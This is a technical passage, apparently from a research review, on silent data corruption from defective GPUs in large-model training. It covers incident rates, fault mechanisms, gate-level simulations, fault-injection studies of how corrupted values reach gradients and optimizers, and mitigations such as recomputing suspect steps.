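ByteDance's count is also incomplete. To save computing time, Lei and colleagues applied some of their checks only to a sample of operations, and they left parts of the model unchecked. Other methods later revealed one more defective GPU, whose error had occurred in one of the unchecked parts. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but offline tests could not reproduce the fault. However, ByteDance regularly repeated whole training tasks and got matching losses each time, which suggests that the checks did not miss many serious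 incidents.

### Newer and larger clusters

Meta published figures for a much larger system in October 2026. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Prometheus, Meta's cluster in Ohio, already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and should grow to about a million. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Meta reduced this to about 11 within a year and is aiming for two.

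Eleven interruptions a day across 8,000 GPUs is one per 17,500 GPU-hours. Llama 3's training had one per 45,600 GPU-hours, including planned interruptions. *TrainMover* cites another Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours in a 1,024-GPU job, or one per 8,100 GPU-hours. So even the rate of ordinary interruptions varies several-fold within Meta.

The Prometheus figures cover nearly every problem that forces a job back to its last checkpoint, and ServerNews gives no separate number for silent corruption. There is no reason to think that silent corruption fell by the same 99% as interruptions overall. One of Meta's hardest problems was poor signal quality in the more than 600,000 connections between the GPUs, and better connections reduce interruptions without making any defective GPU calculate correctly. Applying Llama 3's 1.4% to both periods would assume that silent corruption fell just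 as much, from 14 cases a day per 8,000 GPUs in the early months to about one every six days now.

The incident rates per GPU-hour are a better starting point, although Prometheus uses newer GPUs that may be more or less prone to silent corruption. A million GPUs running all day use 24 million GPU-hours. They would have about seven incidents a day at Llama 3's rate and about 12 at ByteDance's.

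## What is wrong inside a defective GPU

How often a cluster has incidents depends on how many of its GPUs are defective and what each one does wrong. Zheng and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of individual devices, examining 23 defective GPUs. Ten had failed offline tests that ran real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs. They repeated the failed computations on these GPUs and compared the results bit by bit with those from healthy ones.

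### When the faults appear

Half of ByteDance's confirmed cases were found in stress tests before deployment or within two months of it, but 40% were found only about a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this spread that the cause is gradual degradation rather than manufacturing defects. They cite an analysis by the GPU vendor, which says that long periods of intensive computation put electrical stress on the circuits and slowly change their resistance, eventually causing arithmetic errors. They publish no measurements of this drift, so the explanation relies on the vendor's analysis alone.

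A defect that raises electrical resistance could plausibly corrupt data, because higher resistance usually slows signals. At each tick of a chip's clock, its storage elements record whatever signals have reached them. If a signal arrives after the tick, the circuit records an old value and continues with a wrong bit. According to *LLM-PRISM*, a small delay does no harm as long as the circuit has time to spare. Once that margin is gone, errors appear, often only at certain voltages or clock frequencies.

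Degradation can't explain every case, because some of the GPUs were already defective before they entered service. *ITHICA* also counts "early-life failures" as manufacturing defects, meaning weak chips that pass every test before deployment and fail within weeks or months. By that definition, manufacturing defects could account for half of ByteDance's cases or more. The defective CPU servers in the same study varied in age, which is evidence against ageing as the only cause, at least in CPUs. Mitra and colleagues also blame defective chips that escape the manufacturers' tests. But manufacturing defects and degradation can both contribute to the failure of the same chip. For example, a wire that is slightly too thin may pass every test and then fail after a year of heavy use.

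The ages are inexact because Zheng and colleagues measured the time until the first detected corruption, and a fault that rarely causes errors may exist for months before anyone notices it. They also do not report how many GPUs were in service at each age, so the 40% does not prove that the risk rises after a year. If ByteDance installed many GPUs about a year before it began to search systematically, many faults would have been detected at that age even if the risk had not risen.

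### Which operations and circuits fail

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each defective GPU first gave a wrong result. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of GPUs:

| Kernel | What it does | Defective GPUs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GEMM | Multiplies two matrices | 4 |
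| InplaceMoE | Runs a layer that sends each piece of text to only some parts of the model | 4 |
| FlashAttention | Computes how the pieces of a text relate to each other | 3 |
| InplaceLinear | Applies a layer's weights | 2 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales activations to a standard size | 2 |
| Mean | Averages numbers | 2 |
| Scatter | Writes values to chosen places in an array | 2 |
| Fused kernel | Combines several operations | 2 |
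| Internal kernel | Not specified | 2 |

The first four kernels account for 13 of the 23 GPUs. This is unsurprising because, judging by their names, these kernels consist largely of matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in training. But RMSNorm, Mean and Scatter account for six, although training spends much less time on them. Each GPU is counted only under the kernel where an error first appeared, and it may get other operations wrong too.

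Lei and colleagues found a similar mix on the eight machines they examined closely. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention, one in RMSNorm and one in memory. They saw no corruption from communication between GPUs, probably because those connections have several layers of error checking.

Most of a GPU's arithmetic takes place in two kinds of unit. CUDA cores work on individual numbers, and tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices in one go. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on four defective GPUs in six number formats:

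| Unit | Number format | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA core | FP32 (32-bit floating point) | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| CUDA core | FP64 (64-bit floating point) | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tensor core | BF16 (bfloat16) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Tensor core | FP16 (16-bit floating point) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
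| Tensor core | TF32 (a shortened form of FP32) | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Tensor core | INT8 (8-bit integers) | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The researchers suggest that FP32 and FP64 fail more often because they need larger circuits, which have more places for a defect. That fits the first two rows but does not explain why two of the GPUs failed with 8-bit integers and not with 16-bit floating-point numbers.

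In testing, none of the four GPUs showed an error in bfloat16, the format that most training uses. This is limited reassurance, because four GPUs are a very small sample and the test may have missed errors. One of Lei and colleagues' machines did have a fault in bfloat16 matrix multiplication.

### Why some numbers come out wrong and others right

The simplest defect is a stuck-at fault, in which a wire always carries a 0 (or always a 1). Suppose the lowest output bit of an adding circuit is stuck at 0. The circuit computes 2 + 2 = 4 correctly, because the lowest bit of 4 is 0. But it also gives 4 for 2 + 3. Whether a delay defect causes an error also depends on the data, since a late signal does no harm if the new bit is the same as the old one.

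Lei and colleagues tested this dependence on the GPU that sometimes got −8.58 × 10²⁰ wrong. They took the two matrices A and B from the faulty multiplication, scaled them by factors α and β, and computed

C = αA × βB

C is αβ times the original product, and a healthy GPU gives that result apart from rounding. But the scaling changes the bits that pass through the circuits. Multiplying by a power of two, for example, normally changes each number's exponent but not its mantissa. The researchers kept the GPU, the operation and the matrix sizes the same, measured how often errors occurred for different factors, and found errors only in certain numerical ranges.

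Zheng and colleagues ran a related experiment on three GPUs. They repeated matrix multiplications with inputs from different ranges of values and counted any difference from the correct bits as an error. In FP32, GPU 1 and GPU 3 made errors in every range, while GPU 2 made them only in certain bands. In FP64, GPU 3 got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, whereas GPU 2 was wrong less than 1% of the time. (GPU 3 was correct in FP32 in the table above, so the numbers probably do not refer to the same devices in both experiments.)

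Not every defect depends on the input range. A GPU that is always wrong and 50 times too slow is easy to find, but one like GPU 2 can pass a test whose inputs fall outside the range that triggers its errors. This is one reason standard tests miss many defective GPUs.

### Why the same calculation does not always fail

A healthy GPU with suitable software settings gives the same bits every time it repeats a computation, but the defective GPUs that Lei and colleagues observed did not. The GPU in the scaling experiment nearly always got the suspect multiplication right, and its wrong answers were always a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

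One flipped bit in the output could explain the number near zero, since flipping the top exponent bit turns −8.58 × 10²⁰ into about −2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. It could not explain the infinity, because in bfloat16 at least nine bits of the correct result would have to change at once. More probably, something went wrong partway through the calculation and a later step overflowed. Only three different wrong answers appeared, which suggests that the same part of the circuit misbehaved each time. But if there were only a handful of errors, there could not have been many different answers anyway.

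*ITHICA*, a study of CPUs, suggests that whether a defect causes an error depends on the instruction, its inputs, and the state of the whole chip at that moment, including the voltages in its circuits and the work it has just done. The researchers tested this by executing an instruction twice with identical inputs within the same program. On defective servers, the two results sometimes differed. Most of the affected instructions failed at only a few of the places where they occurred in a program, often fewer than 1%.

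The researchers then ran each failing instruction by itself, outside its program, for 100 hours, using inputs that had produced errors before. Only one server made the error again. Another made errors when they included a short sequence of surrounding instructions. The other servers tested made no errors in either version.

Running an instruction more often did not reliably expose a defect either. On 22 servers, only one test program found the defect, although others used the same faulty instruction. On 13 of them, a program that missed the defect had used the instruction more often than the one that found it. This conflicts with Alibaba's finding that failing tests used the defective instruction far more often than passing ones. *ITHICA* points out that earlier studies identified the faulty instruction partly by how often it appeared in failing tests, which would explain some of the correlation.

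GPUs also seem sensitive to such circumstances. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results on two of their defective GPUs, the error rates fell, but NaN values appeared that had not been there before. The researchers suspect that the extra code changed the timing of the computation.

### How often a defective GPU is wrong, and by how much

ByteDance's defective GPUs ranged from producing an error on every replay to producing one in a hundred million replays. At the lowest rate, an engineer would need about 300 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. That would take three and a half days at a thousand replays per second, assuming the replays reproduced the conditions that trigger the error.

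The size of the errors varied almost as widely. In FP32 matrix multiplications on the three GPUs from the range experiment, errors were below 10⁻³ on GPU 2, above 10⁴ on GPU 3, and in between on GPU 1. The number of wrong bits also differed, and on some GPUs the errors affected only a few specific bits.

GPU 2's defect was hard to find because its errors were small and, in FP32, occurred only with certain inputs. Zheng and colleagues compared the defective GPUs' hardware error reports, performance counters, status registers and clock frequencies with those of healthy GPUs and found no difference. The defective GPUs' temperatures also stayed within normal limits. Heat may still matter, because Alibaba's CPUs often failed at ordinary temperatures, and Zheng and colleagues do not report a test in which they varied the temperature.

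### Two faults traced to their source

Lei and colleagues traced one of their matrix multiplication faults to a single part of the chip. They compared the 768 × 2,048 output matrix with the correct result and found errors only in certain regions. Within those regions, the errors recurred at fixed intervals in both directions, mostly as four wrong numbers in a row.

A GPU divides a large matrix into small blocks and distributes them among many execution units. If one unit is defective, errors should appear in the blocks it computed, often at the same place in each block. To check this, the researchers added an instruction that recorded which unit had computed each wrong number, and it was always unit 94. They then gave the same inputs to that unit's vector cores, which do ordinary arithmetic, and the results were correct. Only the unit's matrix core was defective, and it made errors only on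 the instruction that multiplies blocks and adds up the results.

The second case is the memory fault that error correction missed. One bit of a 32-bit number changed after the GPU saved it in the forward pass and before the GPU read it again in the backward pass. The researchers noticed the error because the training software had computed the result twice and the two versions did not match. The bit strings that Lei and colleagues print have 31 digits instead of 32, so it is impossible to tell how much the number changed.

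Memory may also have been involved in another of their cases. The GPU that passed all its tests after a reboot failed again a month later, and the vendor's diagnostic tool reported a memory fault both before the reboot and after the relapse. Lei and colleagues do not say whether this was the same device.

The two traced faults produced very different errors. The defective matrix core corrupted many numbers in one operation, in a pattern that followed the layout of the computation, while the memory fault changed one bit of one number.

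### Simulating defects gate by gate

Researchers can examine only the defective GPUs that someone has found. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, by researchers at NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester, avoids this limitation by simulating defects in a model of a data-centre GPU that includes individual logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. To keep the simulation manageable, the researchers reduced the GPU to two streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. A full data-centre GPU has more than a hundred.

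Each simulation contained one stuck-at fault. The researchers ran 63 small test programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications in various number formats, and compared the final contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 combinations of fault and program produced silent corruption. In another 28,000, the hardware detected an error or the program hung.

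The silent cases contained 600 million corrupted values:

| Type of corruption | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| The value became zero | 50.68% |
| Some bits flipped, giving another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| The value became NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Most of the zeros came from faults in the control circuits, which decide what work the GPU does and where the results go. Wires stuck at 0 do not alone explain the zeros, since the researchers used about as many wires stuck at 1. If a control-circuit fault prevents a calculation, the result never reaches memory, and the memory keeps the zeros it contained at the start. Training software often reuses memory without clearing it, so during training the same fault might leave an old value instead.

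The percentages also count corrupted values, not faults. A silent case contained 24,000 corrupted values on average. A control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, while a fault in the arithmetic units usually corrupted far fewer values. A small number of control faults can therefore account for a large share of the corrupted values in the table, even though the arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area and so contain most of the possible faults.

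Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one wrong bit, whichever part of the GPU was faulty. For Alibaba's CPUs, the share was 72% to 98%. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which the researchers attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents.

The errors also formed regular patterns, as they did on unit 94. A GPU executes instructions for groups of 32 threads at a time, and each thread usually works on its own number. In many of the simulations, every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth number was corrupted, probably because neighbouring threads share circuits.

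*LLM-PRISM* gives three examples from similar simulations of the H100. A fault in a tensor core corrupted 3 × 3 patches of a matrix and flipped the same bit each time. A fault in an arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large error. A fault in the cache, the fast memory close to the arithmetic units, corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

The simulated faults differ from those in ByteDance's GPUs in at least two ways. A GPU that zeroes half of a multiprocessor's output would probably fail a stress test at once, so severe control faults should be much rarer in a fleet that has passed such tests. A simulated stuck-at fault also gives the same wrong answer every time the program runs with the same inputs, whereas all the incidents Lei and colleagues observed were non-deterministic. The simulation paper argues that delays and other defects spread through the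 same circuits and so leave similar patterns. That seems reasonable for the positions of the errors and the bits they affect, but the simulation cannot show how often a real defect causes an error.

### What this means for experiments that flip one bit

Many studies of hardware errors in AI simulate a fault by flipping one randomly chosen bit of one number. This closely matches the memory fault in Lei and colleagues' second case and the effect of a cosmic ray, but it is a poor model of a defective arithmetic unit.

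Such a test can exaggerate how large the errors are. Half of the bits in a bfloat16 number belong to the exponent, so half of all random flips change the number by at least a factor of two, but in the simulations the exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Tensor cores add up bfloat16 products in FP32, and the software may then round the sum back to bfloat16, which removes the lowest 16 bits. Errors were most common in the lowest bits, so rounding would eliminate many of them.

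However, a single flip corrupts one number once, whereas a defective unit can corrupt thousands in one operation and do so again the next time the conditions are right. Random flips also never produce the blocks of zeros that were so common in the simulations. These differences work in opposite directions, so a model that tolerates random bit flips might tolerate a defective GPU better or worse than the test suggests.

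*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* recommends choosing the number and position of flipped bits to match their simulated frequencies, and placing the errors in regular patterns. *LLM-PRISM* does much of this, using more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated faults. However, it gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 40% of such errors involve a single bit. Six of *LLM-PRISM*'s seven authors worked on both studies.

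## How a wrong value becomes a wrong gradient

A wrong number in a matrix product harms the model only if it changes the gradient. Before it reaches the gradient, it passes through several other operations, some of which shrink a large error while others pass it on at full size. Researchers have studied this by training models on defective hardware and by injecting errors into training on healthy GPUs.

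### Three matrix products per layer

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get its output Y:

Y = XW

Each row of X holds the activations for one token, which is a word or part of a word. In the backward pass, the layer receives G, the derivatives of the loss with respect to Y, and computes two more products:

∂L/∂W = XᵀG

∂L/∂X = GWᵀ

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The first product is the weight gradient, which goes to the optimizer. The second is the input gradient, which becomes the previous layer's G.

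If one number in the weight gradient XᵀG is wrong, the optimizer gets a wrong gradient for only that weight. An error in the input gradient reaches the weight gradients of all earlier layers. An error in Y can reach the weight gradients of every layer, because it spreads in both the forward and backward passes.

One wrong activation can change many gradients. Suppose the activation of token i in column j of X is too large by 2, and row i of G is (0.1, −0.3). The two gradients in row j of XᵀG then shift by 0.2 and −0.6. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the same error would shift 4,096 gradients.

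### Why the forward pass limits large errors

Before most of its large matrix products, a language model normalizes the activations of each token. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, RMSNorm computes

y_i = x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_n²) / n)

Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, all equal to 1, and an error turns one of them into a million. The root mean square becomes 15,625, so normalization turns the wrong activation into 64 and the others into 0.000064. No output can be larger than √n, here 64, but the correct information about this token is almost gone. An error of 1% passes through nearly unchanged and hardly affects the other activations.

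In most models, every layer also adds its output to a running total for each token. The wrong number stays in this total, so later normalizations distort the same token again.

A token's wrong activations can affect other tokens only through attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Attention gives each token a score z for its relevance, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

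p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_n))

Softmax turns attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an error changes the last score to −20, that token's weight falls almost to zero and the other two become 0.73 and 0.27. If the error changes it to 20, that token's weight rises almost to 1. Either way, the output is still a weighted average of ordinary values. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so very little gradient flows back through badly distorted scores.

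The last limit comes at the end of the forward pass. The backward pass starts from the model's probability for each possible next token minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest. These differences lie between −1 and 1, however wrong the activations were. The loss also averages over all tokens in the batch, often a million or more, which shrinks each token's contribution to the gradient. These limits don't hold for infinity or NaN, because infinity divided by infinity is NaN.

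The backward pass has no comparable limits. Its results are proportional to G, so if part of G is a trillion times too large, the gradients that depend on it can be too large by the same factor.

### Injecting errors into each pass

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* provides evidence for this difference. The researchers, at the Technical University of Berlin, trained a model with 60 million weights on a single GPU. In about one of every ten training steps, they flipped one bit of an input during some matrix multiplications and restored it right after the instruction, so that the error could spread only through the result. Without faults, the loss on separate text was 4.30 after 1,000 steps.

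The first test compared bit positions. Flips in the mantissa, the sign and the three lowest exponent bits had no noticeable effect. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN. In bfloat16, a flip in the third-lowest exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 16 and one in the fourth-lowest by a factor of 256, so under these conditions training tolerated surprisingly large errors.

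The second test compared the model's five forward and ten backward matrix multiplication kernels. The researchers tracked the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of all squared gradients, which is normally about 2. Some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Faults in the forward pass never did this. In the kernel that probably computes the attention scores, some flips raised the largest score to as much as 3 × 10²⁰, but almost all the measurable increases in loss came from backward faults.

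*LLM-PRISM*, which injected error patterns from simulated GPU defects, found a different ranking. Errors in forward outputs and input gradients did the most damage, with crash rates of about 60%. Errors in weight gradients had little effect, probably because each affects only one layer, while errors in activations and input gradients affect many. The paper attributes the difference partly to averaging, because a job on 16 GPUs divides one GPU's error in a weight gradient by 16. This explanation is weaker because a wrong activation also changes the weights only through weight gradients, which the GPUs average too.

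The two studies still disagree about how harmful errors in the forward pass are. *LLM-PRISM* found them more harmful, possibly because it corrupted blocks of the output, while the Berlin researchers changed one bit of an input. The studies also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

### What the optimizer does with a bad gradient

Most training software clips the gradient before using it. If the norm ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ, often 1, the software scales the whole gradient down:

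g_clipped = g × τ / ‖g‖

Suppose one wrong number raises the gradient norm to 10¹². Clipping the norm to 1 reduces that number to about 1, but it also makes all the correct gradients a trillion times too small. Clipping limits the size of the update, but the error determines its direction, so the step's useful work is lost.

If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so all gradients become zero. The norm can be infinite even when every gradient is finite, because the square of 10²⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

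Adam limits errors in another way. Its running averages for each weight are m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. Leaving out small corrections, one update is

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w_new = w − η m_new / √v_new

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Suppose a weight gets a gradient K that is far larger than usual. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m becomes about 0.1K and √v about 0.032K, so the weight moves by about 3.2η, however large K is. With β₂ = 0.95, it moves by only 0.45η.

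m then shrinks by 10% per step and v by only 0.1%, so the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32η in total. After that, the weight learns too slowly because v is still too large. If K was a thousand times the usual gradient, v takes about 7,000 steps to return to normal.

Similarly, in the Berlin experiments, the loss rose gradually after a three-step fault and then settled slightly above its earlier level. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite, which set the updates to zero and stopped training.

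### Fifteen defective nodes

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* measured errors on real defective hardware. The researchers, from Harvard and Amazon, obtained 15 nodes (servers with several AI accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent corruption. Some had passed these tests at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers paired each defective node with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. All 15 healthy nodes gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective node.

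In the first experiment, the two nodes of a pair ran in lock-step. Each layer of a language model consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. After each block, the healthy node compared the two results and overwrote the defective node's result with the correct one. This kept errors from accumulating. The researchers defined two measures:

mismatch frequency = wrong numbers / all numbers in the output

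mismatch severity = average of |wrong − correct| / |correct| over the wrong numbers

In a second experiment, they let errors accumulate within a training step and reset only the weights after it. They then compared the defective node's gradient g′ with the correct gradient g and recorded the worst ratio over all steps:

worst ratio = max ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

The results for seven of the nodes show how much the defects differ. For frequency and severity, the table gives the highest value among the two blocks and the two passes:

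| Node | Mismatch frequency | Mismatch severity | Worst gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 7,680 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.016% | 7,392 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 0.0011% | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.017 |
| 14 | 3 in a billion | 3.8 | 0.037 |
| 15 | 7 in 10¹⁵ | 0.018 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | None | None | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Each node's worst ratio fell between about 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.051, with a median of 0.008 across all 15 nodes. An error of 5.1% can rotate the gradient by at most about three degrees.

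Node 9 had errors of almost ten trillion times the correct value, but its gradient was never off by more than 1.7%. One likely reason is that severity is measured relative to the correct value, so an error of 0.1 counts as ten trillion if the correct value is 10⁻¹⁴. The two measurements also come from separate runs, so the most severe errors may not have occurred in the run where the gradient was measured.

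Node 14 rarely produced errors in the first experiment, but its gradients contained errors at every step of the second. The researchers suspect that the constant comparisons in the first experiment kept the accelerators from working at full load and so prevented many errors. The same effect may explain why three nodes had no errors in the first experiment. Errors also came in bursts. On nodes 10 and 11, they were most frequent in the first few steps, perhaps because starting the run put extra load on the system.

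### Weights that drift while the loss stays the same

In a third experiment, the researchers left the errors uncorrected and trained a model with about eight billion weights on each node for 2,500 steps. The loss on every defective node was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy node, but the weights increasingly diverged from the healthy node's. On node 13, the weights matched the healthy node's until about step 450 and then diverged quickly.

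The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. The researchers conclude that an error mostly starts the drift by changing the weights slightly, and that training itself then increases the difference.

They also write that the models converge to different optima, but 2,500 steps are too few to establish this. The learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000. Drift also does not necessarily mean damage. Healthy GPUs can produce it too, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Zheng and colleagues saw the loss itself change when the only difference was in the network connections between healthy GPUs, which changed the order of addition.

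They also tested how well the loss reveals errors by changing 10% of the values in tensors (arrays of numbers such as activations or gradients) by 1% or 10% during training. At first the loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 0.1, or less than 5%. Over the next several thousand steps, the difference became even harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the changed values are of typical size, a 10% change to a tenth of them gives a relative error of

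√0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.032

which is close to the worst gradient ratios on the 15 nodes. When Zheng and colleagues recorded all tensors on defective GPUs, wrong values appeared well before any difference in the loss. An engineer who sees the loss change therefore cannot assume that the preceding steps were correct.

### When training becomes unstable

The same 15 nodes did much more damage in some fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further for a specific task. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports results for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 90 runs on defective nodes. In 28 of those runs, the fine-tuned model gave the same answers as the one from the healthy node.

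In most of the others, the errors changed some answers but not the overall quality. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the model from the healthy node got 90.8% of the questions right, and the models from 14 of the 15 defective nodes got 89.7% to 90.8%. These models disagreed with the healthy one on up to 6% of the answers, while shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 7%. On a science test, however, six defective nodes changed more answers than shuffling did, in one case 21% compared with 15%.

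On CosmosQA, a reading test, the loss spiked on nodes 4, 6 and 7. The models on nodes 4 and 7 recovered and finished with 90.3% accuracy. On node 6, the loss spiked near the end of the run, and the final model scored 0%. Node 6's model for RACE, another reading test, also scored 0%, but its models for the other four tasks did about as well as the healthy node's.

Three of the four researchers later looked at why the effects vary so much. They trained a smaller model for 5,000 steps on 12 defective nodes, using several learning rates η and values of β₂:

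| Settings | Final loss on a healthy node | Worst defective node | Nodes with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.0005, β₂ = 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| η = 0.001, β₂ = 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| η = 0.005, β₂ = 0.95 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| η = 0.0005, β₂ = 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| η = 0.0005, β₂ = 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |

The hardware errors did the most damage with settings that also made training less stable on the healthy node. The highest learning rate gave the best result on healthy hardware, but the run failed on one defective node, so avoiding risky settings can mean a worse result on healthy hardware. The result for β₂ fits how Adam computes updates, since one huge gradient moves a weight seven times as far with β₂ = 0.999 as with 0.95. The effect of β₂ may also help explain the earlier results, because the pre-training runs without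 spikes used 0.99 and the fine-tuning runs used 0.999.

The start of training was especially vulnerable. When the researchers ran the first 2,000 steps at the highest learning rate on a healthy node and then continued on the defective ones, no run diverged and the worst final loss was 0.05% higher. Model size also mattered. One node made no errors with the standard model but eventually produced NaN with a model whose layers were more than twice as wide. Training still diverged when the researchers skipped the steps with NaN.

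They also tried to limit each gradient separately, based on its recent size. From the start of training at the highest learning rate, the best version prevented divergence and left only one node more than 0.5% worse. But it raised the loss on healthy hardware by 0.6% and did not prevent the NaN values in the wide model.

### Faults that last for a whole run

He, Hutton and colleagues had already simulated faults in training in *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023), using several kinds of neural network, all small by the standards of language models. They worked out when a fault destabilizes training and proposed returning to an earlier state when a gradient exceeds a fixed bound. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* argues that such a bound would cause false alarms in language models because their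 gradients can become very large without any fault.

*LLM-PRISM* is the largest injection study of lasting faults in language-model training. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, from scratch a total of 7,664 times. One version has 124 million weights and the other has 355 million. Each run used 16 H100s, one of which had a simulated defect that caused errors in a fixed share of training steps on average.

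They measured the result by perplexity, which is e^L for a loss L, so lower is better. A model without faults reached 28.54. Perplexity varied by up to 1% between healthy runs, so the researchers counted a model as unchanged if it stayed within 1% of this value. Across both models and three number formats, 57% to 76% of runs were unchanged. For the smaller model the results were:

| Number format | Unchanged (calculated) | Perplexity changed | Run crashed |
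|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper's claim that FP8 is the most resilient format holds only for runs that finish, and FP8 runs crashed two and a half times as often as FP16 runs. An operator may still prefer a crash to a model that is worse without anyone knowing.

Defects that caused errors in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference to perplexity, but those that caused errors in 5% or more of steps raised it. Even when the defect caused an error in every step, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of models had perplexities of 192 or more. As on the real nodes, faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

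The researchers describe four typical patterns. In the mildest, the loss spikes and recovers. When errors are more frequent, it spikes and then keeps rising. In some runs the loss ends too high without producing a NaN that would alert the operator, and in others it looks normal while the weights drift away. On two language tests, even models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower than the fault-free model. These small drops are hard to interpret because shuffling the data alone changed a score by almost four points in the Mistral experiments.

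### Recomputing the last step

A remedy proposed in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* is to repeat a training step when the update looks wrong. The software calculates R, the typical size of the weight changes in the part of the model where they are largest. It compares the jump in R since the last step, ΔR, with the average jump μ during the early part of training, and repeats the step if

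ΔR > μ / (α √ΔG)

where ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm and α sets the sensitivity. It also repeats any step in which the gradient norm is infinite or NaN. With α = 0.05, there were no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

The researchers trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps:

| Model size (weights) | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
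|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The checks slowed training by about 1% or less.

The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose the two kernels where faults did the most harm, and bit flips that changed a number by a factor of at least 65,000, so the faults were easy to notice. They also switched the fault off during the repeat. Many real defects cause errors so rarely that a repeat would probably succeed, but a node like node 14, which had errors in every step, could go wrong again. The check also misses errors too small to cause a jump, including those behind slow drift.

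### Two cases at ByteDance

The limits of the forward pass apply to activations, but training software also uses integers to track where data belongs. Zheng and colleagues describe a defective GPU that miscalculated the remainder of a division, which determined the table row the program would look up for a token. The wrong number pointed outside the table, so the program crashed a few lines later, at the lookup. As in the related case of mismatched data sizes, the error looked like a software bug. If the wrong number had pointed to another row inside the table, the program would not have crashed, and the model would have trained on the wrong token.

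The second case is the ten runs from one checkpoint. The first two had similar loss spikes, which made a fault in the code or data seem plausible. Runs 3 and 4 then went normally, and the later spikes came at completely different steps. A programming error would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers stopped training and took the suspect machines offline for tests, which confirmed that a GPU was defective. The tests mattered because, without deterministic training, even healthy runs from the same checkpoint do not match exactly.

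### Why small errors and large spikes are compatible

The spikes at ByteDance came with very large gradient values, while on the 15 nodes the gradient was never off by more than 5.1%. One reason for the difference is that the devices were found in different ways. Thirteen of ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs had disrupted a training job, so that sample favours defects with large effects. The 15 nodes had failed stress tests, which can detect any wrong result, however small.

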